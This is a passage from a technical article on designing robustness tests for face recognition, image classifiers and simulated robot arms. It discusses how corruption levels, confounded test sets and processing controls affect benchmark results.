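Both systems performed best on the smile and worst on the scream. In the 2001 version, two other algorithms produced the same order. This order does not necessarily mean that the three expressions are levels of a single variation.

However, nothing measurable increases steadily from a smile through anger to a scream. The order comes from the error rates, so the expressions are sorted by difficulty, and another system could reverse the order. Such a reversal occurred between two systems tested on accessories in the same database. FaceIt recognised 81% of people in a scarf but only 10% in sunglasses, while an Eigenfaces algorithm recognised 27% in a scarf and 48% in sunglasses.

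A tester can grade a single expression by strength, for example from a slightly open mouth to a wide open one. Gross and colleagues also tested on the Cohn-Kanade database, which contains a sequence of images for each expression, but they used only the peak of each sequence. Earlier images could have supplied weaker levels of the same expression. Testers could also grade expressions by how much of the face changes. Gross and colleagues suggest that most expressions mainly change the lower face, which leaves the upper face for recognition, while a scream changes both.

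Without such a scale, treating expressions as separate, unordered strata is safer. Gross and colleagues did this in Multi-PIE, reporting a rate for each named expression. A simple matching method did worst on screams, at 13.7%, and best on squints, at 21.1%, averaged over many lighting conditions.

### ImageNet-C's fifteen types and five levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied the stepwise idea to image classifiers on a much larger scale. Their test set, ImageNet-C, contains 15 types of common corruption in four groups:

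| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

A program applies each of 15 types of variation at five severity levels to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which gives 75 altered copies of every photograph. Some types also vary at random within a level, so fog, for example, has a different shape in each image.

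The researchers discourage training on these 15 types because a system trained on them would seem more robust than it is. They supply four extra types, such as speckle noise and spatter, for developers who want to check their progress.

Each level is a chosen setting of the program, such as the strength of the noise or the width of the blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the results as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", but they state no rule for choosing the settings. Level 3 is stronger than level 2 of the same type, but it is not necessarily as strong as level 3 of another type, because it is only the middle one of five settings.

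AlexNet, an early neural network, was wrong on 43.5% of the original photographs. Averaged over the five levels, its error was 56.5% for brightness, 82.0% for defocus blur and 92.3% for impulse noise. The same five levels therefore added an average of 13 points of error for brightness and almost 49 for impulse noise. The summary score for ImageNet-C adjusts for this difference by dividing by AlexNet's errors, but the level numbers are not adjusted.

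A tester cannot tell from AlexNet's errors alone whether ImageNet-C contains more noise than brightness change, because the amounts may be similar and AlexNet may be unusually sensitive to noise. To distinguish these explanations, the tester needs a measure of change that does not depend on the network.

Levels aren't comparable even between two kinds of noise. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, starts to decline visibly at level 3 under Gaussian noise but only at level 4 under shot noise.

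The same brightness setting can also degrade one photograph and improve another. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that brightening an image makes objects harder to see if it is already bright, but easier to see if it is dark.

### Levels in physical units

Measuring each level in a physical unit lets people compare it with conditions outside the test. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three systems that search drone photographs for missing people. It measured darkness in stops, a photographic unit in which each stop halves the light. Its three levels remove 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, which leaves 33%, 13% and 4.5% of the light. At the darkest level, which the paper describes as a dim dusk exposure, none of the systems found anybody. A rescue service can compare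 these values with the light it measures on an actual evening, which it could not do if the levels were only numbered.

The researchers also checked that a property of the altered images changed in the right direction from each level to the next. For smoke, they measured contrast, averaged over 20 photographs. Rain had no suitable property, because the streaks add sharp edges and the accompanying blur removes them, so the researchers defined its levels by the program's settings, including 120, 350 and 800 streaks per million pixels.

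Equal physical amounts may not be equally difficult, however. At the third level, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's smoke and dust had nearly the same contrast, 0.0475 and 0.0489, and a similar optical depth, a measure of how much light the haze blocks. Yet one detector found 39.1% of the people under one condition and 5.8% under the other. The smoke is grey, while the dust is brown and has coarse grains near the lens, and contrast doesn't measure either difference. They therefore use such measures to order the levels within a type, not to equate one type with another.

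The unit also has to suit the task. The researchers set the length of motion blur in proportion to the whole picture. At the third level, the blur was 100 pixels long in one collection, with pictures 4,000 pixels wide, and 16 pixels long in another, with pictures 640 pixels wide. But most people were a similar size in pixels in both collections. For a person 60 pixels tall, the blur would be longer than the body in the first collection and about a quarter of its height in the second. A fraction of the person's height would have been a better unit of blur for comparing the two.

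A single number can also leave out part of the condition. For example, a lamp's angle doesn't show how much other light there is. Gross, Shi and Cohn tested recognition under 21 flashes from different directions, with the room lights on and then off. With the lights off, FaceIt's rate fell from 0.97 to 0.91 and the MIT algorithm's from 0.94 to 0.72. The flashes were in the same places, but the shadows were deeper without the room lights. The gallery photographs also differed, with room light alone in the first test and a frontal flash in the second, so the lower rates have more than one possible cause.

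A shared unit does not make two factors comparable either. In the Yale photographs, correlation made no errors when the light moved by up to 25 degrees. When the head turned by only 12 degrees, its error over all lighting conditions rose from 29.1% to 75.8%. Some of this increase occurred because Georghiades and colleagues aligned the frontal faces precisely but cropped the others only loosely. When the method searched for the best position and size, its error was 47.0% at 12 degrees and 37.6% for frontal faces.

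### Levels based on human vision

To compare blur with noise, a tester can measure how much each affects human vision. Shen and colleagues begin with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. They define the amount of change as

Δᵥ = max(0, 1 − VIF),

so that 0 stands for the original and 1 for an image that has lost all of its visual information. Instead of choosing five settings, they draw settings at random, apply them to photographs and compute Δᵥ for each result. They then group the images by Δᵥ, work out the accuracy in each group and fit a smooth curve that never rises. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over the whole scale, with every amount of change counting equally.

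They also measured human accuracy on this scale. Online participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and assigned it to one of 16 categories. The 7,718 participants gave about 70,000 answers for images with 14 types of alteration. Their accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. The accuracy curves did not differ significantly among four kinds of noise or among five kinds of blur, but noise and blur had different turning points.

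Testers can use these curves to make levels comparable. Suppose human accuracy falls to 80% at Δᵥ = 0.7 for one kind of blur and at 0.85 for one kind of noise. A tester could call both points "level 3", which would then mean that people find the two conditions equally hard.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of their scale ImageNet-C covers. They divided the scale into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if at least 20 images fell into it. Across the nine types they compared, the coverage of ImageNet-C's five levels ranged from 33% for motion blur and frosted glass to 59% for brightness. ImageNet-C had almost no Gaussian noise images with Δᵥ below 0.5, so it mostly tested strong noise.

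Skipping levels of a variation can change which network looks better. Shen and colleagues found that a network called SIN was more accurate than a closely related one on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but less accurate over the whole scale of noise levels. A ranking from strong noise is a poor basis for choosing a network for a product that will mostly process images with faint noise.

Human-based levels also have limits. VIF works for pixel changes such as noise and blur, but not for a rotated object. Human accuracy depends on the viewing conditions, and people might do better with more than 0.2 seconds to look. Two changes that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for networks. At Δᵥ above 0.8, the most robust networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although human accuracy was about the same for both.

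### The whole curve and a stated limit

A tester can avoid comparing level numbers by measuring how far a change can go before accuracy falls below a stated limit. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli affect perception, have long tested people this way. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) brought the approach to visual recognition systems in *PsyPhy*. They plot accuracy against the level of the change to get an "item-response curve", and look for the point where the system can no longer reliably recognise the object.

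The FaceIt results can serve as an example. Suppose that an application needs a rank-one rate of at least 80%. On the left side, FaceIt scored 0.93 at 17 degrees and 0.75 at 32. If the rate fell evenly between those cameras, it reached the limit at

17 + (0.93 − 0.80) / (0.93 − 0.75) × (32 − 17) ≈ 28 degrees.

The same calculation for the right side gives about 22 degrees. With 68 people, a difference of nine correct answers at one camera accounts for this gap, so it may partly be chance. With a limit of 50%, the crossing points move to about 38 and 34 degrees.

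A result such as "at least 80% up to 22 degrees" is easier to use than a score at level 3 because an installer can compare it with the angle at which people will pass a camera. Measuring in degrees also shows where more measurements would help. FaceIt's performance fell most steeply between 32 and 46 degrees, where there was no camera, and two or three more angles in that gap would have been more useful than the cameras beyond 60 degrees. The even 15-degree spacing of Multi-PIE's cameras makes the angles easier to work with, but also leaves only a few points on the steep part of such a curve.

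A single limit can hide a difference between systems. Shen and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller version of the same network on uniform noise. The larger version was more accurate up to Δᵥ = 0.8, then became much less accurate than the smaller one. A high limit would favour the larger version and a low limit the smaller, so the tester should choose the limit based on the needs of the application before seeing the curves.

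Some curves also fall and then recover. A square table looks different after turning 45 degrees, but looks the same again after 90. The curve for such an object may have several crossing points, and a smooth curve that can only fall would hide the recovery.

Errors on unaltered images also lower the whole curve. For face recognition, Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, remove these errors first. They compare all the people in a collection with one another and find every wrong match and every missed match. They leave out the person involved in the most errors, and repeat this until no errors remain. After that, they alter the photographs step by step and measure the rank-one rate at each level.

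The curve therefore starts from perfect accuracy, and every later error is due to the change. But it covers only people whom the system recognises easily, and the system may also recognise them under more blur than it would other people. The procedure selects people separately for each algorithm, so two algorithms may be tested on different people. To compare them fairly, a tester could keep only the people whom both algorithms recognise without error.

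### When a level destroys the evidence

A strong enough change removes the information needed for a correct answer. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the alteration often hides the object.

Objects usually become unrecognisable at different levels in different images. Fog that hides a small bird can still leave a bus visible. If the object is unrecognisable in 30 of 100 images at level 5, a system that identifies the other 70 and guesses none of the 30 correctly scores 70%, and the missing 30 points do not reflect a weakness. The tester can remove those 30 images, but should then remove the same photographs at every level. Otherwise, the photographs left at level 5 will be easier than those used at level 1.

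Human failure is a useful warning that an image may no longer contain enough information for the task, but it does not prove this. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks in Shen and colleagues' study were more accurate than people when Δᵥ exceeded 0.85, so the images still contained information that people could not use in 0.2 seconds.

The failure of existing systems is even weaker evidence that a level is impossible. Correlation misidentified 73.6% of the Yale photographs in subset 4, but the method that modelled cast shadows identified every photograph in that subset. In the drone tests, none of the three detectors found anyone at the darkest level. After further training on milder darkness, they found between 6% and 19% of the people at that level, so at least some of the people were detectable. The improvement did not carry over to real night photographs.

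In face recognition, two photographs can both be sharp and still not contain enough information to match them. A left profile and a right profile, for example, show opposite sides of the face and have few features in common. When FaceIt had the left profiles as its gallery, it recognised 1% of the right profiles, or one person in 68. The tester has to judge the two images together, because checking the quality of each one separately will not reveal the problem.

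A level beyond this point can still be useful if the system can warn that a picture is unusable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that a drone picture with no detections looks the same to an operator whether the ground is empty or the detector has failed. If a picture is too dark to show a person, the tester can count a warning as correct and report the share of warnings separately from recognition accuracy.

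## Applying the design to objects, scenes and robots

Object recognition tests also use a separate set of images for each type of change. They are harder to interpret than face tests, though, because they usually don't have the same individual in every set or a gallery image to serve as the reference.

A test of car recognition, for example, is likely to compare some cars in sunshine with other cars in snow. The measured effect of snow then includes differences between the cars, just as the effects measured in the FERET groups included differences between people and sessions.

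The factors also change when the test moves from faces to objects. Rigid objects such as cars and chairs have no expressions, so that factor is dropped. Shape and texture become factors because they can vary within a category such as "chair", whereas changing the shape of a face makes it a different person's. Context, meaning the object's surroundings, is also a factor. Which differences count as variation within a category depends on the list of categories. For example, a minivan is an unusual car unless the list also has "minivan" as a separate category.

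In a face test, the tester can state the angle and lighting of the gallery photograph, but an object classifier usually has no gallery. Its training images act as an undocumented reference condition, because whether a pose is unusual for the classifier depends on how often that pose appeared in them. Testers have dealt with this by controlling the training data, choosing typical photographs as the reference, or drawing the reference image themselves.

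### Photographs that depart from the training data

*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explicitly defined variation relative to the training data. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", the usual term for images unlike those a system learned from. The researchers started with PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs labelled with each object's category, location and orientation, and kept ten rigid categories, including cars, chairs and trains. They then looked for photographs that differed from this collection in only one respect: pose, shape, texture, context or weather.

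To find test photographs, the researchers searched the web for odd combinations such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They discarded photographs that had nothing unusual in them or had several unusual properties. For pose and shape, they also divided PASCAL3D+ so that the orientations and shapes in the test did not occur in the training images. Three annotators then removed any training image that closely resembled a test photograph. The web search produced 2,632 photographs.

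In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the test to 13,762 changed images, partly by also searching in Chinese. They added occlusion by pasting cut-out people, animals and plants over 40 to 60% of each object and over part of its surroundings. The table compares ResNet-50's results on the two versions. In both cases, the network was trained on ImageNet and then on 8,532 PASCAL3D+ photographs.

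| Test set | Accuracy, 2021 | Loss, 2021 | Accuracy, 2023 | Loss, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 85.2% | – | 83.9% | – |
| Shape | 73.2% | 12.0 | 68.7% | 15.2 |
| Pose | 73.8% | 11.4 | 76.1% | 7.8 |
| Texture | 76.2% | 9.0 | 67.6% | 16.3 |
| Context | 78.7% | 6.5 | 65.1% | 18.8 |
| Weather | 69.2% | 16.0 | 71.5% | 12.4 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 58.5% | 25.4 |

Unusual context did the least damage in 2021. In 2023 it did more damage than anything except the pasted objects. The kind of network and the names of the factors stayed the same, so the most likely explanation is the new photographs. A loss of 6.5 points therefore describes one collection of unusual backgrounds, and another collection with the same label can give a loss almost three times as large. (The text of the 2023 paper repeats some conclusions from 2021, such as weather being the worst factor for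 classifiers, which its own table contradicts.)

The sets also contain different mixtures of objects. In the 2023 version, chairs and dining tables make up 43% of the texture set, 14% of the reference set and 5% of the weather set. If a network is less accurate on furniture than on aeroplanes, the texture set will look difficult even if texture has no effect. A tester could average the accuracies for each category with equal weight, but the weather set has only 12 sofas and 15 dining tables, so a few photographs would strongly affect that average.

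Selecting photographs by hand therefore supports the claim that the named factor is the main visible change in each one, but not that it explains the whole loss. The occlusion set is closer to a controlled comparison because it consists of PASCAL3D+ photographs with something pasted over them. The 25.4-point loss on this set still doesn't show that occlusion is generally worse than bad weather, since covering half of an object is a severe change.

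The researchers also lacked full control over the training data. The classifiers had already been trained on ImageNet, which may have included the poses and shapes that the researchers kept out of the later training. For a third task, estimating an object's orientation, the networks started from random weights and learned only from the selected images, so the unfamiliar orientations were new to them.

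### The same factor in different tasks

The same factor can affect one task much more than another. A detector has to find each object in a picture and draw a box around it. In the 2021 test, unusual context reduced one detector's score from 72.6% to 35.6%, while ResNet-50 lost 6.5 points as a classifier. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detectors rely strongly on context.

But they also cropped the classifiers' photographs to the box around each object, which removed most of the surroundings. The detector received the whole photograph. The crop probably explains part of the difference between the tasks, and a fairer comparison would include a classifier that is given the whole photograph.

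Orientation scores fell most for unusual shapes (by 18.9 points) and unusual poses (by 17.2). NeMo, a network containing an explicit three-dimensional model of the object, scored 66.7% on reference images, against 62.4% for an ordinary network. Its lead was 11.7 points on unusual poses but only 0.3 points in unusual weather. A developer could conclude from these separate sets that the three-dimensional model helps with geometry but not with snow or fog, which an average over all the sets would not reveal.

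### Typical photographs as the reference

In ImageNet-X, the reference is the three typical pictures of each class that the annotators saw. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. The reference therefore depends on one network, but 115 more accurate models also classified 99.4% of the typical pictures correctly on average.

The researchers also checked whether their list of sixteen factors left out anything important. They asked annotators to sum up the main difference in one word. The 20 most common words, including "close-up", "top-view" and "grass", all fitted a factor on the list.

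They measure a weakness by comparing the errors on one factor's photographs with the errors on all photographs:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on the factor's photographs) / (1 − accuracy on all photographs).

A ratio of 1 means that the factor's photographs are no harder than the rest. The researchers tested a Vision Transformer, a common type of network, which misclassified about 16% of all photographs. Its ratios for texture, occlusion and uncommon subtypes were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it was wrong on roughly a third of those photographs. It was wrong less often than average on photographs with an unusual pose, pattern or brightness.

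If a factor's photographs make up a share p of the test, the ratio cannot exceed 1/p, even if every error falls on them. With every tick counted, pose applies to around 80% of the photographs, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.25. Keeping only the main factor of each photograph reduces the pose group to 15,031 photographs and raises the limit to 3.3, but it also leaves some very small groups. Only 41 photographs have "multiple objects" as their main factor, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

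Weaknesses also differed between kinds of object, which a single ratio for a factor such as "darker" does not show. The Vision Transformer made errors more often on dogs when the picture contained several objects or an unusual breed, on snakes when something partly hid the animal, and on clothing and household goods when the picture was dark or in an unusual style, such as a sketch.

All these results are associations, because the photographs in a group differ from the typical pictures in more ways than the named factor. A developer can use the labels to see where errors are concentrated, or that training with random colour changes made a network more sensitive to pose, but not to isolate the effect of texture.

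The variations in ImageNet-X also appear in the networks' training data. The researchers labelled 12,000 training images in the same way and found a similar mixture of factors. ImageNet-X thus measures how well a network handles less typical examples of what it has learned, whereas OOD-CV is meant to measure how well it handles something absent from its training.

### The same object, drawn again

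With rendered images, a tester can vary the conditions while keeping the same object, as a face test does with a person. Ibrahim and colleagues generated about 1.1 million images that show an object with a single change from its standard setting, and their other images combine changes.

Eleven networks averaged 82.7% accuracy on new objects in the standard setting after each whole network was trained further. Changing the pose reduced this average by 50.0 points, the background by 22.1, the size by 20.2, the position by 6.4 and the colour of the lighting by 3.2. Each object serves as its own reference, so differences between objects cannot explain these losses.

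The researchers suggest that position and lighting colour did little harm because developers can imitate both with simple edits to training images, such as shifting the picture or its colours. No such edit can show an object's other side. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Even with exact control, the result for each factor applies only to the changes tested. The lighting factor covers only the hue of a spotlight, so the loss of 3.2 points is no evidence about dim rooms or strong shadows. The 7 million images show only 2,700 different objects, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

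The measured loss depends on how the network was further trained, as well as on the network itself. When the researchers trained only a simple final layer and left the rest of the network unchanged, the average loss from pose was 42.0 points instead of 50.0, although accuracy in the standard setting was also lower, at 72.3%. Training the whole network on objects in their usual position may have made it rely more on that position.

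Testers can skip the further training, but the reference accuracy is then very low. CLIP without further training recognised only 30.1% of the objects in the standard setting and 16.0% when the pose varied. The low accuracy may be due to the rendered style or to difficulty matching the objects to the category names, so the test would be weak evidence of how CLIP handles pose in photographs.

### Three meanings of "pose"

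The researchers behind all three tests included ResNet-50, and the results for pose look contradictory:

| Test | What "pose" means | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-X | The object is turned or placed differently from three typical pictures | Among the least harmful factors for 12 of 17 groups of classes |
| OOD-CV-v2 | The orientation is absent from the last stage of training | Loss of 7.8 points, the smallest of six |
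| Rendered objects | A program rotates the object away from its usual position | Loss of 50.6 points, the largest of five |

Differences in the networks' training may explain some of the disagreement, but the different definitions of pose alone could produce it. ImageNet-X annotators could tick "pose" for a dog that faced left instead of right. The training images contain many photographs like that, while a rendered car standing on its bumper differs from them much more.

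Calling a classifier "robust to pose" means little without the range of poses tested and the reference pose they are measured from. A test with rendered images can give both as numbers, and users of OOD-CV can reconstruct them from its orientation labels. ImageNet-X has only a tick for pose and a short description, and readers cannot tell from the tick whether an object was turned by 10 degrees or 90.

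These three tests used networks from 2023 or earlier. Their scores show how the choice of images affects a result, but they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current classifiers.

### Robot tasks with one change at a time

Robot tests in simulation can combine a fixed object with a complete task. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions, such as to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate. Most systems tested on it are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Several complete more than 95% of the original tasks.

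Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered these tasks along seven dimensions, which they divide into 21 more specific changes. The full test has 10,030 tasks:

- For the camera, they increase its distance to as much as double, move it around the scene, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- For the robot, they change the angles of the arm's joints at the start.
- For the light, they vary its colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
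- For the background, they replace the textures of the room and the work surface.
- For the layout, they add unrelated objects or move the object that the robot should pick up.
- The remaining two dimensions are image noise, such as blur, and the wording of the instruction.

They also sort the tasks into five levels, using the success rates of four systems instead of the size of the change.

It is less obvious in robot tasks than in classification what has to stay fixed. A photograph of a cup has the same correct label in any light. In a robot task the goal stays the same, but if the arm or the cup starts somewhere else, the arm has to move differently to reach it. A system that has memorised one path can succeed in the original task and fail in the altered one even if it sees the cup perfectly well. The robot and layout sets therefore test arm control as well as vision.

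In a first experiment with ten systems and variants, success fell by an average of 62 points when the camera changed and 60 points when the arm started in another position. The two smallest drops were 23 points for new backgrounds and 25 points for reworded instructions.

### When a small loss is not robustness

Fei and colleagues doubted that the result for instructions meant the systems understood different wordings, so they removed the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest systems, performed almost as well as before on a group of tasks about picking up different objects. It did much worse only on long tasks with several steps.

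They then changed the instruction's goal from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object. Rewording had done little harm because the instruction had little influence on the robot's movements.

The same could happen in any robustness test. A system that gives the same answer whatever the image shows will score no worse when the light changes. Testers can spot such a system in classification by its low reference accuracy, but the robots had excellent reference scores because each familiar scene had a familiar task. A tester can guard against this by adding a control set in which the correct answer changes, and checking that the system's answer changes with it.

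Dividing the layout set also showed that several systems coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved. Fei and colleagues infer that the systems had learned where the target usually is. The combined layout score covers both changes, so it doesn't show this difference.

In the camera set, the researchers moved only the outside camera, so robots with a second camera on the wrist kept one unchanged view. This makes it harder to compare them fairly with robots without a wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of the camera tasks, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%.

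The wrist camera probably helped with lighting as well. The version with a wrist camera succeeded in 85.8% of the lighting tasks and the version without it in 68.2%. When the researchers replaced the outside camera's images with black frames, three systems still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks using the wrist view. With both views black, success fell almost to zero. A wrist camera helps in use, but a high score on the camera set is not evidence that a system can interpret an unfamiliar viewpoint. Testing that would require moving both cameras or removing the wrist view.

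### Robot systems in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six newer systems on the same 10,030 tasks, three times each. Some of the six also use a model that predicts how the scene will develop. The table gives average success rates for ten systems and variants in the final 2025 test and for the six newer systems.

| What changes | Ten systems, 2025 | Six systems, 2026 |
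|---|---|---|
| Camera | 26.1% | 58.26% |
| Starting position of the arm | 26.6% | 60.35% |
| Image noise | 49.1% | 82.5% |
| Object layout | 58.5% | 80.0% |
| Instruction | 62.8% | 84.3% |
| Light | 67.1% | 95.42% |
| Background | 71.6% | 87.8% |

Each average depends on which systems the researchers chose, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress. Still, the newer systems did better under every change. Changes to the camera and the starting position remained the hardest, and each of the six systems scored lowest on one of these two. Wang and colleagues describe the robot set as a change in the robot's appearance or body, but in LIBERO-Plus it consists of different starting angles for the joints. Their description could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the systems fail when they control an unfamiliar robot.

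The individual results show that the undisturbed test now barely distinguishes these systems. The last column is the average over all the changes except the change in instruction.

| System | Undisturbed | Camera | Starting position | Average of six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPI (π0.5) | 96.52% | 70.63% | 75.12% | 85.31% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.63% | 72.65% | 52.56% | 80.47% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.92% | 57.03% | 68.37% | 78.78% |
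| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.88% | 64.40% | 38.40% | 75.12% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.10% | 40.22% | 55.63% | 73.91% |
| FastWAM | 96.55% | 44.65% | 72.04% | 70.69% |

OpenPI rises from last in the undisturbed test to first under the changes, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 falls from first to fifth. This reversal is weaker than it looks because the undisturbed test barely separates the six systems. Their scores lie within 1.58 points, and OpenPI is only 0.03 points behind FastWAM, less than the variation between repeated runs.

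The researchers consider only OpenPI, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM suitable for strict comparison, because they could not yet confirm that their runs of the other three followed the official procedure. The scores of the first three differ by 1.36 points without the changes, and their average scores differ by 14.62 points with them, so the spread is wider under the changes even when the unconfirmed runs are left out.

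GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM show the same pattern as the hypothetical systems A and B. Their average scores are less than 5 points apart, but GR00T-N1.7 leads by about 20 points when the camera changes, and FastWAM leads by about 34 when the arm starts in another position. In a workshop where people often knock the camera, GR00T-N1.7 would be the better choice if the simulated results carry over to real robots. The researchers warn that their simulated scores do not establish this.

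The instruction scores depend heavily on how the testers reword the instructions. Wang and colleagues also ran LIBERO-Para, which rewords each instruction without changing its meaning. The average success rate was 70.87% on LIBERO-Para and 84.34% on the instruction set in LIBERO-Plus. Cosmos Policy ranked second of six in LIBERO-Plus and fifth in LIBERO-Para. The researchers therefore report the two results separately and leave both out of the average for visual and physical changes.

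## When a test set varies more than its label says

A test set is confounded when it differs from the reference condition in something besides the factor in its name. In FERET's fc probes, for example, both the camera and the lighting changed. If a system recognises fewer people in fc, the cause could be the lighting, the camera or both.

Phillips and colleagues nevertheless concluded from their results that researchers could work on compensating for changes in illumination. Lighting was a plausible cause, but a different camera can also change the sharpness and contrast of a face. The photographers would have needed two more pictures of each person to separate the two causes, one with the new camera under the old lights and one with the old camera under the new lights. The September 1996 test also included digitally altered photographs, which could have shown the effect of lighting with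 the camera held constant, but the published results leave them out.

Losses on the duplicate sets have more possible causes. When people came back on another date, the size of the face in the picture, the pose, the expression and the lighting could all differ too. A low score on these sets is therefore evidence that a system has trouble with photographs from different occasions, but it doesn't show that ageing is the reason. Ageing cannot explain any of the losses on the fc set, because both photographs come from the same day.

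A high score on a confounded set is easier to interpret than a low one. A system that identifies 95% of the duplicate probes can handle all the changes together, and probably each one alone, unless two of them offset each other. If it identifies 50%, any of the changes could be responsible. The drop in accuracy on a duplicate set is therefore a rough upper limit on the drop caused by ageing. The drop was much smaller in CAS-PEAL, where the room stayed the same for six months, which is consistent with this.

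Having different people in each set also confounds comparisons between them. The Good, the Bad and the Ugly avoided this by using the same people in all three parts. A tester could do something similar with FERET's saved scores by keeping only the people who have both an fc photograph and a duplicate. The two sets would then contain the same people, although fc would still combine changes in camera and lighting.

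### Altering the same photographs in thirty ways

Another way to keep the people the same is to alter existing photographs. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with three standard collections for face verification. The best known is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half show one person twice and half show two people, and accuracy is the share of pairs a system judges correctly. The other two are CFP, with 7,000 pairs that include profile views, and YouTube Faces, from which they made 5,000 pairs using the middle frame of each video.

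The researchers applied 20 common corruptions, including fog, motion blur, several kinds of noise and random shapes that cover part of the face. They also made 10 changes to people's appearance. Each of the 30 changes has five levels, so every collection has 150 altered versions. The researchers then tested 19 face recognition networks and three commercial services.

The table shows the LFW results for AdaFace, the network with the highest average accuracy under the appearance changes. It scored 99.83% on the original photographs.

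| Change in appearance | Average of five levels | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 96.48% | 96.82% | 95.74% |
| Older | 96.60% | 96.81% | 96.24% |
| Mouth closed | 96.69% | 96.86% | 96.49% |
| Mouth open | 96.65% | 96.82% | 96.44% |
| Eyes closed | 96.61% | 96.79% | 96.34% |
| Eyes open | 96.71% | 96.82% | 96.59% |
| Head turned left | 96.79% | 96.82% | 96.74% |
| Head turned right | 96.77% | 96.82% | 96.69% |
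| Glasses and fringe | 99.31% | 99.78% | 98.44% |
| Makeup | 99.70% | 99.67% | 99.78% |

The first eight changes affect different parts of the face, yet their level 1 scores lie within 0.07 points of one another. AdaFace lost about 3 points at level 1, the mildest version of each change, and only another 0.1 to 1.1 points between level 1 and level 5. If the changes themselves caused the loss, a slightly open mouth would have to lower the score almost exactly as much as a slightly older face, and most of the loss from each would have to occur at level 1.

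The editing method offers a simpler explanation for the 3-point drop at level 1. Kang and colleagues changed age, mouth and head position with PTI, which first rebuilds a real photograph inside an image generator so that the generator can alter it. The rebuilt face may differ slightly from the real one even before any alteration. The researchers added glasses and fringes with HiSD and makeup with BeautyGAN, and neither program caused a 3-point drop at level 1. These results suggest that PTI itself lowers scores by about 3 points, though Kang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

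It is less clear how the two eye changes were made. The main text cites PTI for all changes of expression, while the appendix names GANSpace for the eyes. GANSpace finds ways to adjust an image inside a generator, so a real photograph would probably still have to be rebuilt there first. That would explain why the eye changes have the same loss as the other six.

At level 1 of these eight changes, all 19 networks lost between 3.0 and 3.3 points, including SphereFace, which had the lowest accuracy on the original photographs, 98.20%. Something that makes every face a little harder to recognise would normally hurt a weak network more than a strong one. At level 1 of facial distortion, for example, which warps the picture, SphereFace lost 5.5 points and AdaFace 0.3. We would expect nearly equal losses if the same 200 or so of the 6,000 pairs went wrong for every network, perhaps because the tool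 failed completely on a small number of photographs.

This affects which changes appear most harmful. Kang and colleagues conclude that age changes are the most harmful and accessories the least. But if the tool caused AdaFace's loss at level 1, making people younger added only about 0.3 points to that loss on average, compared with 0.5 for glasses and a fringe. At level 5, the added losses were 1.1 and 1.4 points. Glasses with a fringe would then be more harmful than a change of age, although this calculation assumes that the mildest age change has almost no effect of its own.

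### A control for each processing step

A tester can check this explanation by passing every photograph through the tool without asking for any change. This produces three versions of the test: the originals, the rebuilt photographs and the edited ones. The loss then divides into two parts:

total loss = (original − rebuilt) + (rebuilt − edited).

The first part is the loss caused by the tool, and the second is the loss caused by the change. If AdaFace scored about 96.8% on the rebuilt photographs, the tool would account for nearly all of the loss at level 1. A score near 99.8% would mean that the mild changes themselves lower accuracy.

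The tester should also record which pairs each network gets wrong. If the same pairs fail whether the generator opened the mouth or turned the head, the rebuilding step is a likely cause. The tester could then look at those images to see what the generator produced, such as a different face or a blank picture.

The control has to include everything else that happens to an edited photograph, such as cropping, resizing and saving. Otherwise, the difference between the original and rebuilt versions could come from image compression.

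OODFace happens to contain a control of this kind for another alteration, the colour shift. According to the appendix, the maximum hue change at level 1 is zero, so the program processes each photograph without shifting its colours. AdaFace scored 99.82% on this version, almost the same as on the originals. SphereFace lost 0.58 points, so even processing that seems harmless may affect some networks.

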